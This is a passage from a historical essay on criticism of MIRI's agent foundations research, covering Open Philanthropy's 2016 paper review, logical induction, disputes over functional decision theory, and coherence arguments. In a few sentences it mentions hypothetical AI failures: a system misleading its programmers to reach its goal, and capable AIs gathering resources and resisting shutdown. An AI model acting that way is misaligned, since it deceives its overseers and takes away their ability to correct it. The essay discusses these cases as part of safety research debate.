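By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint venture between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and MIRI was a candidate for a large grant. Open Philanthropy found the institute's work unusually hard to evaluate, so it commissioned a review of five papers or results from the previous 18 months:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about formal systems that reason about their own proofs.
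- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, about giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect logic.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, about predicting calculations whose answers may take very long to arrive.
- An unpublished result called logical induction.

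Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Amodei) divided up the papers, with two reviewing each one. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who handled grants on AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda. Everyone involved at Open Philanthropy then met for a day to compare impressions.

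They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research they might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers generally found the mathematics "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though they thought better of the paper on self-reference. The advisers compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

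Open Philanthropy therefore declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It granted $500,000 for one year instead. Its reasons for making the smaller grant included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

This is the best available comparison between forum comments and commissioned review, because the people whose work was reviewed normally relied on forum comments. Reviewers filled in a questionnaire on how hard the result would be for someone else to obtain, whether the authors knew the relevant literature, and whether the argument was sound, all of which a forum commenter can ignore. One outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* listed nine works on learning from delayed feedback, including some that the authors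 had missed. By contrast, Slepnev proved his cooperation result on LessWrong in 2010 but did not discover the academic literature on such programs until two years later.

The process had weaknesses. Some reviewers left questions blank. Reviewers also disagreed about how hard the main results of *Asymptotic Convergence* were to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it "in a day or two", while another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. Some of the advisers had ties to MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with it, and two others had attended the 2013 meeting. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped to write, so the sample may not have included MIRI's best work.

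### The reviewers' objections and Soares's replies

Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Soares (2016) answered 24 excerpts from them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Only a handful of the excerpts were technical objections, mostly about *Asymptotic Convergence*.

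In that paper, a forecaster predicts a series of outcomes but sees each one only after a delay, which may be very long. It can consult a collection of predictors. If the collection contains a Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning one that makes the best possible forecast from the available observations, the forecasts of the paper's algorithm converge to that predictor's forecasts. The proof compares predictors over a sequence of test rounds.

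One outside reviewer found several gaps in a lemma that the main theorem depends on. The number of test rounds is random, so learning that a particular round took place can reveal something about the outcomes, which the proof didn't account for. The proof also applied an inequality that holds for a fixed threshold to a random one, which can give nonsensical results. For example, a score may have only a small chance of reaching some fixed number, but it is certain to reach a threshold equal to the score itself. Finally, the proof assumed without justification that a certain sequence was a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current state.

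The reviewer suspected that the authors could fix the proof "with considerable effort". Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote a note confirming that the quantities in question depended only on earlier observations and did form a Markov chain, and the authors added this to the paper. Soares did not comment on the random threshold, for which the reviewer had suggested a fix.

The same reviewer asked why the authors had not tried the simplest standard method, the exponentially weighted average. It gives each predictor a weight that shrinks exponentially as its errors accumulate, then averages the forecasts. Soares replied that the paper already contained a case in which this fails. In that case, a single fair coin flip determines every outcome in a batch, and the forecaster sees none of them until the batch ends. One predictor always predicts heads, another always predicts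 tails, and the Bayes-optimal one gives even odds.

Suppose each batch is ten times as long as the one before, and errors are squared. The predictor that always says heads makes no errors in a batch of n heads, so its total error after that batch is only about n/9 even if it was wrong in every earlier round. The predictor that gives even odds has a squared error of 1/4 in every round, for a total of about 0.28n. The weighted average therefore gives heads a probability close to 1, although the next coin is fair. Soares added that letting old errors fade does not fix the reviewer's proposed method.

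Several objections to *Inductive Coherence* were philosophical. The paper describes an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical statements as it computes, and eventually makes them logically consistent. One adviser doubted that this captured anything about safe reasoning. The adviser argued that a system could miss some logical patterns and still be safe if its confidence matched its accuracy, while an inductively coherent system could be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time. Soares agreed that "the perfect is the enemy of the good" and described the research as an attempt to use simple models to fill basic gaps in the theory of good reasoning, but he did not argue that the definition was a standard of safety.

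An outside reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and that a person who had to decide quickly would not know how far to trust its current answer. Soares replied that he was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideals of reasoning from evidence cannot be computed, so he regarded a computable method as progress, however slow. This is a reasonable account of the mathematics, but the reviewer had wanted help for reasoners with limited time.

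The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar prompted the clearest argument about motivation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose an AI builds a successor only if it can prove the successor safe, and the successor will act only on proofs in the same system. The AI would need to prove that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, which had caused trouble for proof-based agents on LessWrong, rules this out in general. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in higher-order logic, the language of several proof-checking programs. In their approach, a reasoner that assumes the existence of n + 1 infinite sets of a certain enormous size can trust proofs that assume only n of them. This allows a chain of successors of any chosen length, but each generation uses up one assumption.

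The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One of the internal advisers also thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but doubted that the problem would ever arise. The adviser expected advanced AIs to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it helps but do not depend on proving theorems. Even an AI that did depend on proofs could limit itself to a large finite number of successors.

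Soares answered that if heuristics approximate a method that does not work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. The contradictions come from self-reference, which is not unique to logic. He thought using a large finite number would work around the problem without explaining it. His argument shows how Gödel's obstacle might also apply to heuristic reasoners, but does not establish that it does.

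The other internal adviser argued that a reasoner could judge its own reliability from experience, as people do. Soares agreed with most of this and said humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could influence what kind of AI people build first. No theorem in the paper could settle either question. The exchange did not change the programme.

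### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews began, the grant's lead investigator asked Soares to predict how outside reviewers would rate each paper. Soares gave percentages, but warned that he had not thought about them very hard.

| Paper | Forecast: good / "meh" / bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% / 65% / 25% | The only outside reviewer praised it highly |
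| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% / 57% / 35% | One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% / 35% / 40% | Open Philanthropy reported very mixed reviews |

Soares predicted the tone of the reviews well. He expected people to say that *Inductive Coherence* was correct but that they did not see what problem it solved, and one outside reviewer wrote much the same. He also foresaw complaints that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard methods. His predictions about correctness were less accurate. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found gaps and said the proofs had not established the theorem, though not that it was false. The paper on self-reference was also received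 better than Soares predicted, as he had thought most readers would not understand it.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and suggested that they might reflect weak exposition, or results whose importance was hard to judge from the papers alone. Yudkowsky had already offered a more general defence, arguing that useful safety ideas would have simple cores that looked obvious afterwards, and that a complicated proof was usually a sign of confusion. He may be right, but then we would expect unimpressed reviewers whether the research was going well or badly, so MIRI needed a result that outsiders would recognise as good.

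### Logical induction

Soares had told the reviewers that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone, and that he counted them as a single result. *Inductive Coherence* is about assigning probabilities that fit the logical relationships between statements. If two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is false. *Asymptotic Convergence* is about assigning probabilities that match observed frequencies. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should give a distant digit about a 1 in 10 chance of being 7. A good reasoner should do both, but the obvious algorithm for each prevented the other from working.

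Soares later wrote that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week, and that the hard part was Garrabrant's realisation that these abilities were separate and that they conflicted. The reviewers had mostly judged how hard the theorems were to prove once someone had posed the problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues combined the abilities in *Logical Induction*, which MIRI released in September 2016. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of $0.30 represents a probability of 30%. New prices appear each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders are computer programs that must choose their trades in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

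A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without bound. The possible gains and losses on a given day are what the trader's holdings would be worth under each way of assigning true or false to statements that fits the theorems proved by that day. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

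Both earlier requirements follow from this idea. Suppose a statement costs $0.40 and its negation costs $0.50. A trader can buy both for $0.90 and will eventually receive $1, whichever is true. If such gaps kept appearing, the profits would have no limit, so in the long run the prices must become logically consistent. Now suppose the market keeps charging $0.15 for shares in "this digit of π is 7" when the digits are too distant to calculate in time. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells these shares gains an average of $0.05 on each. The market can prevent endless profits only by moving its price toward $0.10, to match the frequency.

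"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Each day the algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and adds their orders together. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can make almost no money, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.

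The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the criterion guarantees good behaviour only eventually, without saying when. The reviewers had made the same two complaints about *Inductive Coherence*. But the mathematics was now much more impressive, because one simple criterion implied many properties that researchers had previously pursued separately.

The result soon attracted discussion on two mathematics blogs, Scott Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized* and *The n-Category Café*. A sceptic commenting on MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal suspected the bloggers were already close to the institute. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, but confirmed that the other blogger, Qiaochu Yuan, had been an unpaid intern and attended its workshops. The sceptic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable.

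The sceptic lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI. Open Philanthropy announced the grant in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). It was worth $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual sum the funder had declined to give in 2016. MIRI reported in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the funder had come to think better of MIRI's technical output after the logical induction paper. One expert's favourable opinion did much to answer the doubts about technical quality. MIRI quoted the funder's reference to a "very positive review" of the work by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety.

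### Dewey asks for a reason

The question of relevance remained open. A few months before the larger grant, Dewey published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design" on a forum for effective altruists. Colleagues and MIRI staff had already commented on a draft, but he wanted people outside that group to be able to correct him.

Dewey first tried to state MIRI's case: advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Without a satisfactory account of how an AI should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes in designing AI, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. They should therefore begin by developing such an account. Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed version of the case, after which Dewey found this one the most compelling.

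He accepted many of MIRI's criticisms of existing theories but doubted that better ones would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design an AI system or fix its faults. The closest precedent was AIXI, which as far as he could tell had inspired a couple of good researchers but had not helped anyone build anything. He also thought that if the research were very promising, more AI researchers would support it. He considered whether MIRI's distance from academia could explain the lack of support, since few philosophers had taken up its decision theory, which he rated highly. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately, so he did not think they had misunderstood them.

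Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he saw a better option in training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He still wanted some of the theoretical work to continue, because few others would fund it and he might be wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this.

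Soares called the summary of MIRI's case decent but wanted to change its account of mistakes. He wrote that small early decisions could make a system very hard to align later, much as a choice made in the early 1970s about how the C programming language stores text was still causing security flaws decades afterwards. He expected most flawed designs not to work, or to fail in obvious ways. He also argued that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already had. He thought the theories of Bayes, Turing and Shannon were better precedents, since they had shown people what the right tools were.

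Dewey then asked for one or two foreseeable failures that the research would address. He was confused by Soares's earlier answer, because Soares had said that MIRI often thinks about such failures but had explained its work on logical uncertainty without naming one. MIRI's side replied with several, such as a system that misleads its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its goal. They added that a research problem usually had no simple link to a particular failure, since the theory was supposed to help with many failures at once. Dewey wrote that he was thinking about it further, and the exchange stopped there.

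Dewey and Soares disagreed about what would count as a motivation. Dewey wanted an explanation of how a theorem would lead to a safer system, whereas Soares thought researchers in basic science can seldom give one in advance. The history of science gives Soares some support, but it cannot show that this particular basic science will be useful.

### Whether the demand for motivation changed MIRI's agenda

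Years of conversations with Karnofsky and his advisers may have influenced MIRI's second research agenda, but the public record does not show it. MIRI announced in May 2016 that it would study the safety of systems descended from current machine learning, alongside agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted the value of agent foundations if deep learning led quickly to advanced AI, but the announcement came before the grant decision that September. Taylor, one of the researchers behind the new agenda, explained that it was meant for a pessimistic case in which AGI might arrive soon and be no easier to understand than current deep learning. She gave this forecast as her reason and did not mention the reviewers.

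MIRI did not abandon the question that the reviewers had criticised. It published *Logical Induction* the same month as the reviews, and Soares said the progress made him more confident that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction. But he changed his view of how to explain the work. He had tried to answer Dewey's questions about specific failures, and now thought he should have said at once that MIRI did not choose problems that way. Halfway through the review, a summary by Dewey had shown him many misunderstandings he had missed.

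The demand for motivation had a clearer effect on funding. It contributed to the smaller grant in 2016 and may have put off other donors. MIRI's fundraiser that autumn raised $589,248, short of its $750,000 target. Two fundraisers the year before had raised about $955,000 in total. The sceptic who lost the bet suspected that Open Philanthropy's criticism was partly responsible, while Soares thought some donors might be expecting Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's costs. Later donations made up the shortfall. In 2019, after MIRI began keeping most of its new research private, Open Philanthropy gave it another $2,652,500 over two years and said its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as before.

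## 2018 to 2019: philosophical objections to the programme's assumptions

Open Philanthropy's advisers had mostly doubted that agent foundations would be useful. In 2018 and 2019 two academic philosophers argued that functional decision theory, one of the programme's best-known products, was wrong. In the same period Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether intelligence could have a simple mathematical theory.

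### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory in 2017 as a successor to the timeless and updateless theories that LessWrong users had worked out in 2009. An agent's decision function is the rule that turns a situation into a choice. As in timeless decision theory, the agent chooses as though it were setting that function's output everywhere the function is computed, including inside a predictor that simulates the agent.

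The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, puts the theory in the same form as its rivals. Each of them scores an action A by adding up the utility of A in every possible state of the world, S, weighted by a probability. They differ in which probability they use:

- Evidential decision theory uses the probability of S given that the agent does A.
- Causal decision theory uses the probability that S would come about if the agent did A.
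- Functional decision theory uses the probability that S would come about if the agent's algorithm produced A in this situation.

The algorithm has only one output, so considering any other means supposing something mathematically false, like 34 + 42 being 77. Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and called this the theory's main open question.

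### A referee's objections

A philosophy journal asked Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, to referee the functional decision theory paper. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. He then published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018), partly to explain why the theory had trouble gaining acceptance among academics.

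One of Schwarz's examples is blackmail. You can pay $1 to keep a ruinous secret from getting out, and you will never face such a choice again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people and seldom blackmails those who would refuse, so functional decision theory recommends refusing and accepting ruin. Schwarz called this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed. He admitted that his complaint was "not much of an objection". Yudkowsky and Soares thought it irrational to pay, and neither side could prove its view from neutral premises.

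Schwarz gave a second case, aimed at people who judge decision theories by how well their followers do. In it, you are sure that having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, you might never have been born, so it recommends that you have one. Someone in your place who follows causal decision theory stays childless and is happier. A commenter replied that the story is contradictory if every generation must choose alike, because some first ancestor would have had no reason to accept the misery. Schwarz answered that he had meant the father's choice to be only probably the same, and that he could see no statistical sense in which followers of functional decision theory did better.

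His report also raised technical objections. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that rule, if the theory recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, so the agent could not compare its options. Slepnev's proof-based agents had run into a closely related problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that they could adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. Schwarz pointed out that the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent under each supposition, which they arguably cannot do if the supposition contradicts arithmetic.

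In the report, the referee named two earlier theories that the paper had overlooked: Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory and a proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Slepnev had found his academic precursors by accident, whereas pointing out such references was part of the referee's job.

### The bomb

MacAskill posted his critique on LessWrong after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested doing so as a quick way to understand why academics and LessWrong users disagreed. The critique's best-known example is called Bomb.

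You have to take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did or predict your choices again.

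Functional decision theory tells you to take Left. The reason is easiest to see by comparing the two policies before the predictor acts:

| What you do on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If she errs |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, and you pay nothing | You burn to death |
| Take Right | A bomb in Left, and you pay $100 | No bomb, and you pay at most $100 |

If you count burning to death as equivalent to losing $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10 million ÷ 10²⁴, or $10⁻¹⁷, while taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Taking Right is the better policy only if you count such a death as worse than losing about $10²⁶.

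But you can see the bomb, so you know that taking Left means certain death and taking Right means losing $100. MacAskill proposed a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who knows exactly what each action will bring should take the one with the best result. He thought any plausible decision theory had to satisfy it. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory take Right, and he considered taking Left worse than even the strangest action either theory recommends.

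Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on a draft, replied in the thread that the odds were part of the decision problem. He argued that someone who sees the bomb and complains about the policy of taking Left is like a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour and then calls the bet irrational. Another MIRI employee, posting as Vaniver, compared the complaint to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded.

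Several commenters attacked Guaranteed Payoffs with an older puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in a desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take the traveller to town only if she expects to be paid $1,000 on arrival. Paying once in town is a certain loss, so a traveller who follows the principle would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves the traveller in the desert. This is a better reply than the gambling analogy, because here following the principle usually leads to death.

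One commenter noticed that the predictor's simulation might or might not see a bomb. If it sees none, your seeing one means the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. If it sees one, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. A person who cared only about their real self would still take Right, but updateless decision theory cannot represent that kind of selfishness, because its agents value whole histories of the world and cannot single out one copy as "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for applying the theory to people, but not to AIs, since nobody needs to make them selfish. Dai later made the same distinction between people and AIs when discussing counterfactual mugging.

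Defenders of functional decision theory kept returning to the Bomb case. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) went through MacAskill's objections one by one, and a LessWrong reader called its treatment of Bomb "to put it mildly, unsatisfactory". *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) discussed Bomb again.

### Choices or policies

Both sides accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about whether a decision theory should be judged by the single choice a person faces or by the policy that produced it.

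MacAskill distinguished a standard for right action from a procedure for deciding what to do, and used chess to illustrate. Checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. He collected passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares said that their agents "achieve more utility", and found that they mostly seemed to mean utility over a lifetime of following the theory. If so, they were recommending a procedure, which did not compete with causal decision theory, a standard for single acts. He preferred to apply causal decision theory to everything separately, so that it could be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates. He added that the best procedure depends on the world. For example, nobody should adopt functional decision theory in a world where people burn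 its followers at the stake.

Demski replied that these distinctions do not refute the main argument. A causal agent that could choose its procedure for future problems would often pick the functional one, while a functional agent would keep its own. He also offered a definite measure of success, the expected utility of a policy calculated from the probabilities that hold before the agent sees anything.

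MacAskill had heard this measure from Demski in advance and had a counterexample. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argued that you should still order avocado if your choice is judged by your earlier probabilities. Demski answered that a policy can give different responses to different discoveries, so "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even by the earlier probabilities. The best policy here matches ordinary learning from evidence, whereas in Bomb it does not. Demski's reply works and makes his measure more plausible than it first sounds, but it gives no reason to accept that measure over MacAskill's.

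Schwarz reached the same conclusion in an exchange under his own post. He agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought it fairer to compare theories across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He wrote that he could not prove that this test was better. A LessWrong user had argued that the person being blackmailed might be only a hypothetical version of the real one, and that this version's refusal keeps the blackmail from ever happening. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

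It is natural for people designing an AI to compare policies, because they choose a procedure before they know which situations the AI will face. MacAskill accepted that this was a serious project, but he expected its answer to be much messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the machine's computing power and on facts about the world.

Some of his other objections apply even to someone who judges policies. One concerns what counts as running the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign wherever yours prints none, and none wherever yours prints one. The two machines compute the same function if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different functions if it isn't. MacAskill concluded that no physical fact settles whether a predictor is running your algorithm, so no fact settles what the theory recommends. A commenter replied that the problem itself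 fixes the interpretation, so if your simulation answers in French, "deux boîtes" counts as "two boxes" because it plays the same role.

Demski took the underlying difficulty more seriously. He wrote that lacking an account of these impossible suppositions would seem damning if any other theory could do without one. He had argued that none could, since "physics is math" and so even ordinary causal suppositions are mathematical ones. A commenter objected that one can describe a physical system by equations and ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed, and that this question is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. He also granted that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining the "fair" problems in which its agents were supposed to do best, and pointed to a simple class of one-player games in which he thought one could define them. He amended his case for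 the theory but continued to defend it.

### Realism about rationality

Issawiki's *Something like realism about rationality* dates the phrase "realism about rationality" to an essay Ngo published in September 2018. He used it for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but nobody can give a simple formula for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Someone who thinks of intelligence as being like momentum will find it natural that there is an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even when they do no harm.

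Ngo linked his doubts about agent foundations to his doubts about this mindset. He said he was explaining his position more than arguing for it, but he gave as a reason that human minds, human concepts and neural networks are all messy. He also suspected that the community around LessWrong attracted people who already shared the mindset. If so, the forum's readers would have found it hard to notice the assumption.

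Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, gave the fullest reply. She compared science to a tower, with general theories at the bottom and messier, more specific ones above. She argued that a general theory of intelligence can be simple even if every actual brain is complicated, just as a theory of planets is simpler than a map of Africa. How far down the tower engineers must go depends on the danger they are trying to prevent. They need mechanics to stop an aircraft breaking up and chemistry to stop its fuel exploding. In her view, the danger from AI comes from a very general feature of optimisation, which is that pursuing an imperfect measure hard enough defeats its purpose, so safety depends on the most general theories.

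Another reader, who had once agreed with Kosoy, said that Ngo's essay had caused "a crisis of faith". The reader argued that better algorithms are often more complicated. For example, the simple way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, a more complicated way takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. Kosoy replied that a theory could explain what intelligence is and how it depends on computing power even if the best algorithms were ugly.

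Demski later reviewed Ngo's essay and thought it misdescribed him. He expected rationality to be more like fitness, and said that this was a reason to study it. He compared MIRI to someone telling biologists that they should want to discover the theory of evolution. In response, Ngo restated his objection. He distinguished understanding how something works from understanding its nature, and said his real doubt was about studying intelligence by taking it to a perfect limit. He argued that "perfect fitness" is probably a meaningless idea, and that perfect rationality might be too. He added a note to the essay recommending the new version.

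Demski partly agreed with the restatement. He said his recent work on "partial agency" was already moving away from perfect rationality, and that logical induction had been a step in that direction because it replaced an uncomputable ideal with something a computer could run. He did not say that Ngo had influenced him.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed a sharper test, which was whether a theory of rationality can be precise enough for people to build further layers on it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the circuits underneath because addition almost never fails. Looser theories, such as those of management or political liberty, can guide what people build directly from them, but errors accumulate when one layer rests on another. Shah thought that MIRI's theories would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AI, and that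 this was too many steps for an imprecise theory. Demski agreed that their disagreement depended on this point. Daniel Filan, who did not work at MIRI, replied that layers can tolerate faults below them, as computers keep working when some transistors fail, provided the theory includes a limit on how large its errors may be. Shah doubted that this limit would be tight enough to be useful, since theories of how deep learning generalises seldom gave tight limits on error.

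That exchange came closest to naming evidence that could settle the matter, namely a theory of realistic, limited agents with error bounds narrow enough to use. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* ("HRAD" is highly reliable agent design), Issa Rice, posting as riceissa (2020), tried again to find what divided the two sides. Discussion there also centred on how precise a theory must be to support several layers. Some arguments for the research, such as that it makes people less confused about agency, need no such theory and are hard to refute by experiment or proof.

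The two disputes were also separable. Shah doubted that agent foundations would yield a precise theory, yet he sided with Demski on Bomb.

### What the critics changed

Academic journals continued to publish related work. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. A commenter on MacAskill's post thought that the philosopher Brian Hedden's "counterfactual decision theory" looked like a version of functional decision theory.

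The argument resumed on LessWrong in the summer of 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). *Not Even Wrong* reports that nearly all analytic philosophers sympathetic to the LessWrong community complain about its philosophical errors, especially in decision theory. The post's karma fell to −13 on LessWrong but stood at 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nine days later another writer suggested that LessWrong users had never been doing decision theory and should call their subject "commitment theory", the study of which promises people should already have made to themselves. That post, which reached 61 karma, adopted MacAskill's point that the theories were not rivals and kept every recommendation, including the one to burn. Readers scored this friendly restatement of the criticism much higher than the hostile version,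 but the difference in tone makes it hard to say how much the content mattered.

None of the theory's main defenders abandoned it in these exchanges. Dai grew less confident in updateless decision theory because of its unsolved problems, many of which Dai had raised before either philosopher wrote. Ngo reported the largest change. In 2025, a critic of the field quoted Ngo's old arguments at length in a thread under Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. Ngo replied that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now held a view very close to the realism he had once criticised.

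A defender of philosophical criticism could say that it works slowly, or on people who have not yet chosen a field, and there is some evidence for this. Ngo's change took years, and the reader who had a crisis of faith says the essay caused it. The critic in the 2025 thread was an outsider who had absorbed the arguments of 2018 and used them to question whether the field deserved money or status. The number of newcomers who read such threads and chose other work without posting about it cannot be determined from the forums.

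## 2018 to 2023: objections by counterexample

Between 2018 and 2023, critics looked for counterexamples, first to a widely repeated argument that any very capable AI will maximise expected utility, and then to almost two hundred proposals for making an AI report what it knows. A general claim is hard to defend once someone finds a case where it is false. Functional decision theory was easier to defend against the Bomb case, because its supporters could accept that it requires you to burn in that case and still support it.

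### From coherence to goals

An agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action with the highest average value across its possible results, weighted by their probability. According to the argument, "coherence theorems" show that any agent that does not do this will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. A very capable AI would avoid dominated strategies, so people should expect it to maximise expected utility. Many writers added that such an AI would probably gather resources and resist shutdown.

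The usual illustration is a money pump. An agent pays a penny to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, another to swap strawberry for chocolate, and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. It ends up with the flavour it started with and is three pennies poorer.

Shah disputed the step from utility to goals in a 2018 post. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarises his argument that maximising a utility function does not imply having goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a machine that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives a score of 1 to the exact series of twitches it performs and 0 to everything else, yet nobody would expect it to seize power. The ice cream buyer may also be maximising utility if it values the series of trades and not the flavours.

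According to the reply, this was technically sound but missed an important connection between the axioms of utility theory and goal-directed behaviour. Shah granted in discussion that the trick fails if one also specifies what a system would do in circumstances that never arise. He kept his main conclusion that coherence arguments do not imply danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions an AI might have.

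Grace (2021) answered in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still describe a pressure towards goals, even if they don't make goals certain. A commenter replied that a stronger pressure would not help, because if "maximising expected utility" covers any behaviour, a push towards it is not a push towards goals.

### Preferences with gaps

Both sides of that exchange took it for granted that the theorems existed. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose results may be uncertain. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

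- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

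An agent can violate completeness even if it always chooses something when it has to. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, explained in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it contains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar. This second person has a "preferential gap", which completeness rules out.

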